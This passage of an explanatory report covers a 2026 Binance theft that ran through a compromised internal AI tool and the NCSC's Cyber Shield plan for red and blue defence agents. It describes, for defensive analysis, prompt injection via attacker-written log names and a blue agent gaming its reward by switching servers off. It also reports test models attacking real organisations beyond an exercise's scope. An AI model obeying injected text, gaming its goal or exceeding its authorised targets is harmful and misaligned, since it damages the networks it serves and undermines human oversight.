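On 20 October, the attackers used Engineer B's computer to reach the internal AI tool, then used the tool to take over the computers of Engineer A and of Engineer C, who also worked on the wallets. On Engineer A's computer they found a token that let them deploy containers, and so run their own programs on Binance's systems. Nine days later, they logged on to Engineer C's computer, used Engineer A's stolen credentials to deploy a container and ran the script that began the theft.

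Five wallets sent out 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes. Binance suspended withdrawals after an internal alert about large transfers, but some unauthorised transfers still went through, the last almost four hours after the first. The attackers had used 50 signing transactions to manipulate the account, and Binance had to devise new procedures to revoke the authorisations, according to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026).

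Binance froze about $2.85 billion, 45% of the amount stolen. The company said it was repaying every customer whose funds the thieves took. It also rebuilt the AI tool, its access controls and the affected wallet system.

### What the AI tool contributed

Neither Muncaster nor The Straits Times explains how the attackers used the tool to take over the two computers. They might have planted text for it to read (prompt injection), used Engineer B's logged-in session to give it ordinary commands, or altered it to deliver malicious code to colleagues. Binance referred only to "compromised internal AI tooling", so the tool may not have been an agent, and the theft should not count as a known case of prompt injection.

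Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, thinks the AI tool was the only new element in the Binance hack. He lists the others as a poisoned software installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an over-broad deployment permission, and says none of them required an AI model. He argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that most experts have asked what attackers can do with their own AI, while few have asked what attackers can do with the victim's.

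The published timeline supports Segal, since attackers have used all of those methods for years. But the thieves could still have used AI, for example to write the recruiter's messages or the malicious code. *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, told the Oxford Union in November that AI was helping attackers and that crypto companies suffered three or four hacks a day. Zhao was speaking about the whole industry, so he and Segal could both be right.

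### Which measures would have helped Binance

Whichever method the attackers used, Binance's AI tool gave them a path from one engineer's computer to two computers used for wallet work. Tighter limits on what the tool could reach would have closed that path. The NCSC's advice on least privilege, and on threat modelling that covers services a system can reach indirectly, applies well here. Following this advice might only have delayed the theft, because the attackers had already spent four months looking for a way in.

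Controls on the deployment token would probably have helped more, because the attackers needed to run their own program whichever way they got in. Binance could have required a second person to approve any new container that could affect the wallets. That person would have needed to work outside the wallet team and on a separate device, because the attackers already controlled two of the team's computers and might have used one to approve the other's request.

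It is less certain that a shorter token lifetime would have helped. If the attackers copied the token on 20 October, a one-day limit would have made it useless by the 29th, but they could have copied a new one for as long as they controlled Engineer A's computer.

Shutting down the AI tool on 29 October would probably have achieved nothing, because the attackers had used it nine days earlier to get what they needed. By then, Binance could stop them only by revoking authority over the wallets, and it had no procedure ready for that. A rehearsed procedure could have reduced the later losses, though the XRP left too quickly for almost any human response. Closer monitoring of the tool would have given Binance nine days to notice something wrong, but the activity came from a real employee's computer and may have looked legitimate.

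A precaution that the NCSC recommends for agents could have made Engineer B's assignment harmless. Segal advises running unfamiliar code in a disposable virtual machine, which protects the employee "whether or not you noticed anything was wrong". To his credit, he recommends this over detection even though his company makes software for detecting suspicious activity on video calls. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra also wants stricter control over what employees can download and run, but accepts that developers' laptops are among the hardest to restrict without getting in the way of their work.

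Segal also suggests that employers promise not to punish anyone who reports running a suspicious file while looking for another job. He has no evidence that Engineer B kept quiet, but anyone in that position has an obvious reason to. The promise costs nothing, and employers might get the warning weeks earlier.

Binance said it had detected and prevented 57 other suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. If there were no further attempts, it stopped 57 of 58, or 98%, and still lost $6.3 billion.

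## The NCSC's plans to use agents for defence

The Binance thieves moved the XRP within minutes, less time than most organisations take to decide how to respond to an alert. The NCSC expects more attacks to move too fast for human defenders, and it wants AI agents to help stop them through a project called Cyber Shield. It described the project on 7 July 2026, six weeks before it advised organisations to put agents in sandboxes and deny them network access by default. A defensive agent can do little from inside a sealed sandbox, so the NCSC's advice will be hard to apply to Cyber Shield.

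### How Cyber Shield would work

"Red" agents would look for weaknesses in a network as an attacker would, and "blue" agents would defend it, like the human red and blue teams in security exercises. In a hospital, for example, a red agent might find that an out-of-date server lets outsiders run their own commands. A blue agent would install the missing update or block the vulnerable connection, and the red agent would repeat the attack to check that it now failed. The hospital's agents would share the finding so that other hospitals' agents could look for the same flaw.

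Automated scanning of British networks already exists in some form, but fully autonomous fixing does not, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. The agents would therefore first identify vulnerabilities and threats and later move on to automated fixes, as Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input* explains.

The organisations that own the networks would control the agents. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* adds that owners, government bodies or regulators would set limits on the agents' actions. The NCSC will have to settle whose limits apply when they conflict. For example, a regulator might want every hospital to install an urgent update immediately, while one hospital forbids automatic restarts during surgery.

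The NCSC gives speed as its reason for these plans. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* quotes its warning that attackers' work that once took weeks can now take minutes. The NCSC also expects a "patch wave", in which AI uncovers flaws faster than most organisations can fix them. In July it had not yet detected attacks by fully autonomous AI systems, Asokan (2026) reported in *UK Announces AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” As Frontier Model Fears Escalate*.

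The project has funding but no public deployment date. GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, said in May that the capability would be operational within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*. In October the government gave Cyber Shield £60 million, including a £25 million fund for British AI and security companies. It set aside another £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find vulnerabilities across the economy. It also plans to scope a "regulatory sandbox" for agentic security tools, which usually means a scheme for testing products under a regulator's supervision, not an isolated environment for containing an agent. The Next Web's *UK puts £130m into AI cyber defence in a £600m+ AI package* (2026) notes that the government did not say how far the tools would act without human oversight.

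### Why defenders cannot use AI as attackers do

On 21 September Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, published the NCSC blog post *One does not simply defend agentically*, which lowered expectations. It opens with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are always technical and defenders' problems are always political.

Chismon starts from the point that attackers can tell more easily than defenders whether they have succeeded. An attacker's program either breaks in or does not, so an AI agent can try many methods and keep the one that works. Defenders often have no such signal. If a hospital changes its firewall and then has no incidents for a week, the change may have worked, or nobody may have attacked.

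Mistakes are also worse for defenders, because they act on the live systems they are trying to protect, whereas an attacker's mistake may only mean that the attack fails. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) gives Chismon's examples of an update that takes down the VPN staff use to connect remotely and a firewall rule that breaks part of the business. Chismon wrote that some board members would see little difference between this and an attack, "except that the board can't shout at an attacker over the phone". He concluded that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it.

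Many of the delays are also organisational. *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026) gives examples such as getting the budget to replace an old server or finding a time when staff can install updates. An AI agent can write the request for a new server in seconds, but somebody still has to find the money to buy it.

Cyber Shield's design partly addresses the point about success signals, because a red agent can check whether an attack still works after a fix. But the attack would also fail if the blue agent had switched the server off, so rewarding the blue agent only for defeating the red one would risk specification gaming. Designers would also have to measure whether doctors and nurses can still do their work, which is much harder to automate.

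Chismon promised a research agenda as part of Cyber Shield, but acknowledged that nobody has yet made autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy. In the meantime, he advised organisations to start with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat reports for human analysts, and to keep improving their security in the traditional way. The UK, Australian, Canadian and New Zealand agencies had taken a similar position in August in NCSC-NZ's *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* (2026), calling human oversight essential.

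### The November warnings

In its annual review of 3 November, the NCSC judged it highly likely that criminals or hostile states would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028. (Ransomware locks an organisation's files until it pays.) If Cyber Shield takes the full five years GCHQ allowed, it will not be operational until 2031. Hospitals and power companies should therefore plan to face the first such attacks without it.

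Most successful attacks in the year to 31 August still used familiar methods. According to The Next Web's *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (2026), 88% of incidents at large organisations began with phishing, misuse of a valid account, or an attack on a public-facing application or remote service.

On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in attacks using AI agents since September, just after these figures end. Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, attribute the attacks to "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets AI agents carry out an attack. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The NCSC found that the attacks were faster,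 cheaper and more persistent, but not new, and said that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them.

It is only partly reassuring that the attacks are "not novel". If an attacker can afford to try a known weakness on 100 organisations, and agents cut the cost of each attempt by 90%, the same budget covers 1,000. Organisations that were too small to be worth attacking can then become targets. But the defences are also familiar, and organisations can install updates and require a second proof of identity at login without waiting for defensive agents.

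### Practitioners who doubt Cyber Shield

Several security practitioners think the NCSC is automating the wrong thing first. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK cyber agency plans AI shield for critical networks*, quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who asks how autonomous fixing could work on networks that "can't run a basic patch cycle". Krell cites a National Audit Office finding that nearly a third of government IT is outdated. He also says that equipment connecting office computers to industrial machinery goes without updates because neither side's team claims to own it. He adds that an agent cannot fix a system nobody knows exists.

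The best reply is that two government pilots of frontier AI models helped to identify and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, according to the Cabinet Office. AI can evidently help with an ordinary backlog. However, the Cabinet Office did not say how many of the flaws were serious or whether any agent applied a fix by itself. Krell's point about ownership also still applies, because if nobody owns a machine, nobody can authorise an agent to change it.

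Kevin Marriott of Immersive, another security company, asked whether the findings of a large-scale scanner might "disappear into the abyss". Automated fixing is meant to prevent that, but the NCSC plans to automate detection first. This order is safer, though in the early years it could give overworked IT teams a longer list of faults and no extra help fixing them.

Michael Jepson of CybaVerse, which tests organisations' defences, told Computer Weekly that most organisations are breached through weak passwords and poor configuration rather than flaws an AI agent would flag. He is probably right about how breaches happen but underestimates what agents could find. Martin notes that in most of the summer's incidents the AI models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. A red agent could look for the same weaknesses on its owner's network.

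### Hutchins's case against fighting AI with AI

Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, makes a broader objection in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie*. Fast automated attacks are much older than today's AI. A language model is slow compared with SQL Slammer, a 2003 program that doubled the number of computers it had infected every 8.5 seconds.

Hutchins thinks companies that sell AI for sorting security alerts are speeding up the wrong step. After an analyst confirms an attack, other departments often have to agree on a response, which can take days. He cites the security company CrowdStrike, which found that attackers in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to get from their first foothold to another machine or to greater access. If containing an attack takes 30 minutes, the average attacker will already have got that far, even if AI sorts the alert instantly.

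He would rather prevent attacks by protecting stored passwords, giving every machine a different administrator password and stopping office computers from connecting to one another unnecessarily. For alerts that are rarely false, he recommends a fixed rule that immediately disconnects the affected machine. Existing security software includes this as a standard feature, and it doesn't need generative AI.

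Hutchins's argument works well against products that only sort alerts, but less well against Cyber Shield, which would also automate the response. The NCSC also plans to use AI for prevention. In AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, the NCSC and the AI Security Institute (AISI) describe three uses, including system hardening, which means removing weaknesses before anyone attacks. Hutchins also writes that AI-automated attacks are extremely rare, but that is hard to maintain after the NCSC's November findings. In early December, Haigh's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* warned that frontier models were changing the risks for every organisation.

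Hutchins is still right about the order of work. A fixed rule is faster than an agent, costs less and does the same thing every time. An agent is worth its extra risk only where the evidence is too varied for a rule, or where somebody has to work out which response would do the least harm.

### The August advice applied to a defensive agent

A blue agent that can disconnect any machine and install any update has roughly an administrator's access, so it could do damage across the whole network. An attacker who took over a hospital's agent could use it to shut the hospital down. Least privilege would prevent this, but it would also leave the agent unable to defend any server it can't reach.

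The hospital can reduce the conflict by letting the agent read logs from every machine but giving it no credentials to change them. To disconnect a server, the agent would send a request to a proxy that accepts only a few kinds of action, checks them against fixed limits and adds the credential itself. The limits might allow the agent to disconnect only one clinical server per hour.

Such limits matter because a blue agent reads text that attackers can write. An intruder can choose file names and login names that appear in the logs, and could use them to instruct the agent to disconnect a healthy server. With the limit in place, the intruder might take one server offline this way, but not the whole hospital.

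Red agents need a strict boundary because they are instructed to attack. Anthropic's test models attacked real organisations that they mistook for part of an exercise. A hospital's red agent, for example, should be able to reach only addresses that the hospital owns and has agreed to test, and a person should check the list of addresses before each run.

The NCSC's advice to be able to "pull the plug" also needs adapting. Shutting down a blue agent during an attack removes a defence when the hospital most needs it, and an attacker might try to provoke the shutdown. The hospital should be able to revoke the agent's permission to act while keeping it monitoring.

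### Isolating a hospital server

Suppose a blue agent notices a hospital server copying stored passwords and contacting dozens of other machines at 2.10 a.m. on a Sunday. The server sends blood test results to the wards. This looks like an intruder, but it could be badly timed maintenance. Isolating the server, by cutting its network connections, would stop an intruder from spreading but would also stop the results from reaching the wards.

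With a human in the loop, the agent alerts the on-call engineer. She takes 15 minutes to wake up, log in and read the evidence, and another ten to ask the laboratory what would happen if the results stopped. She approves the isolation at 2.35. If the intruder arrived at 2.10, she is four minutes faster than the average attacker CrowdStrike recorded, but the fastest needed 27 seconds.

With a human on the loop, the agent isolates the server at 2.10 while an engineer watches. If the alarm is false, she reconnects the server at 2.25, and the wards have to telephone the laboratory during the 15 minutes it is disconnected. The hospital has to pay an engineer to be awake at that hour.

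With a human out of the loop, the agent isolates the server at 2.10 a.m. and nobody reviews the decision until staff arrive at 8 a.m. This contains an intruder just as quickly, but a false alarm now keeps the server isolated for almost six hours.

The choice therefore depends heavily on how often the agent is wrong. Suppose it raises 20 such alarms a year and 19 are false. False alarms would take the server offline for just under five hours a year with an engineer on the loop, and for about 111 hours with nobody reviewing them. If a person approves each isolation and judges every alarm correctly, false alarms cause no downtime, but an engineer who has got up for 19 of them may well refuse to isolate the server when the alarm is real.

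The hospital could avoid part of this dilemma by giving approval before the emergency. The NCSC envisages system owners authorising agents to make significant changes in real time, according to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*. Doctors and engineers could agree in advance which machines the agent may isolate, and on what evidence. This would not meet Chismon's standard that a person should weigh each action, because staff would be approving a type of action without knowing the circumstances. It is a reasonable compromise for actions that are narrow and easy to undo.

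Chismon's post includes a framework for identifying such actions, based on the automation's reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Isolating a receptionist's laptop passes easily because "you can always reconnect an endpoint," as Hutchins puts it, and the receptionist can use another computer in the meantime. The blood results server is harder to judge because an engineer can restore its connection in seconds but cannot undo a delayed transfusion. The hospital might authorise in advance only a partial isolation of that server, blocking most connections but keeping those to the laboratory and the wards. An intruder could still use the remaining connections, so the engineer would have to decide quickly whether to cut those too.

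At national scale, the biggest concern is how many organisations a single mistake could affect. If hospitals' agents share warnings and follow the same rule, one false warning could disconnect blood results servers across a region on the same night, and neighbouring hospitals could not easily take each other's patients. The NCSC could stagger the response so that a few hospitals act automatically and the rest wait for a person to confirm the warning, but the hospitals that waited would be exposed for longer if the warning was real.
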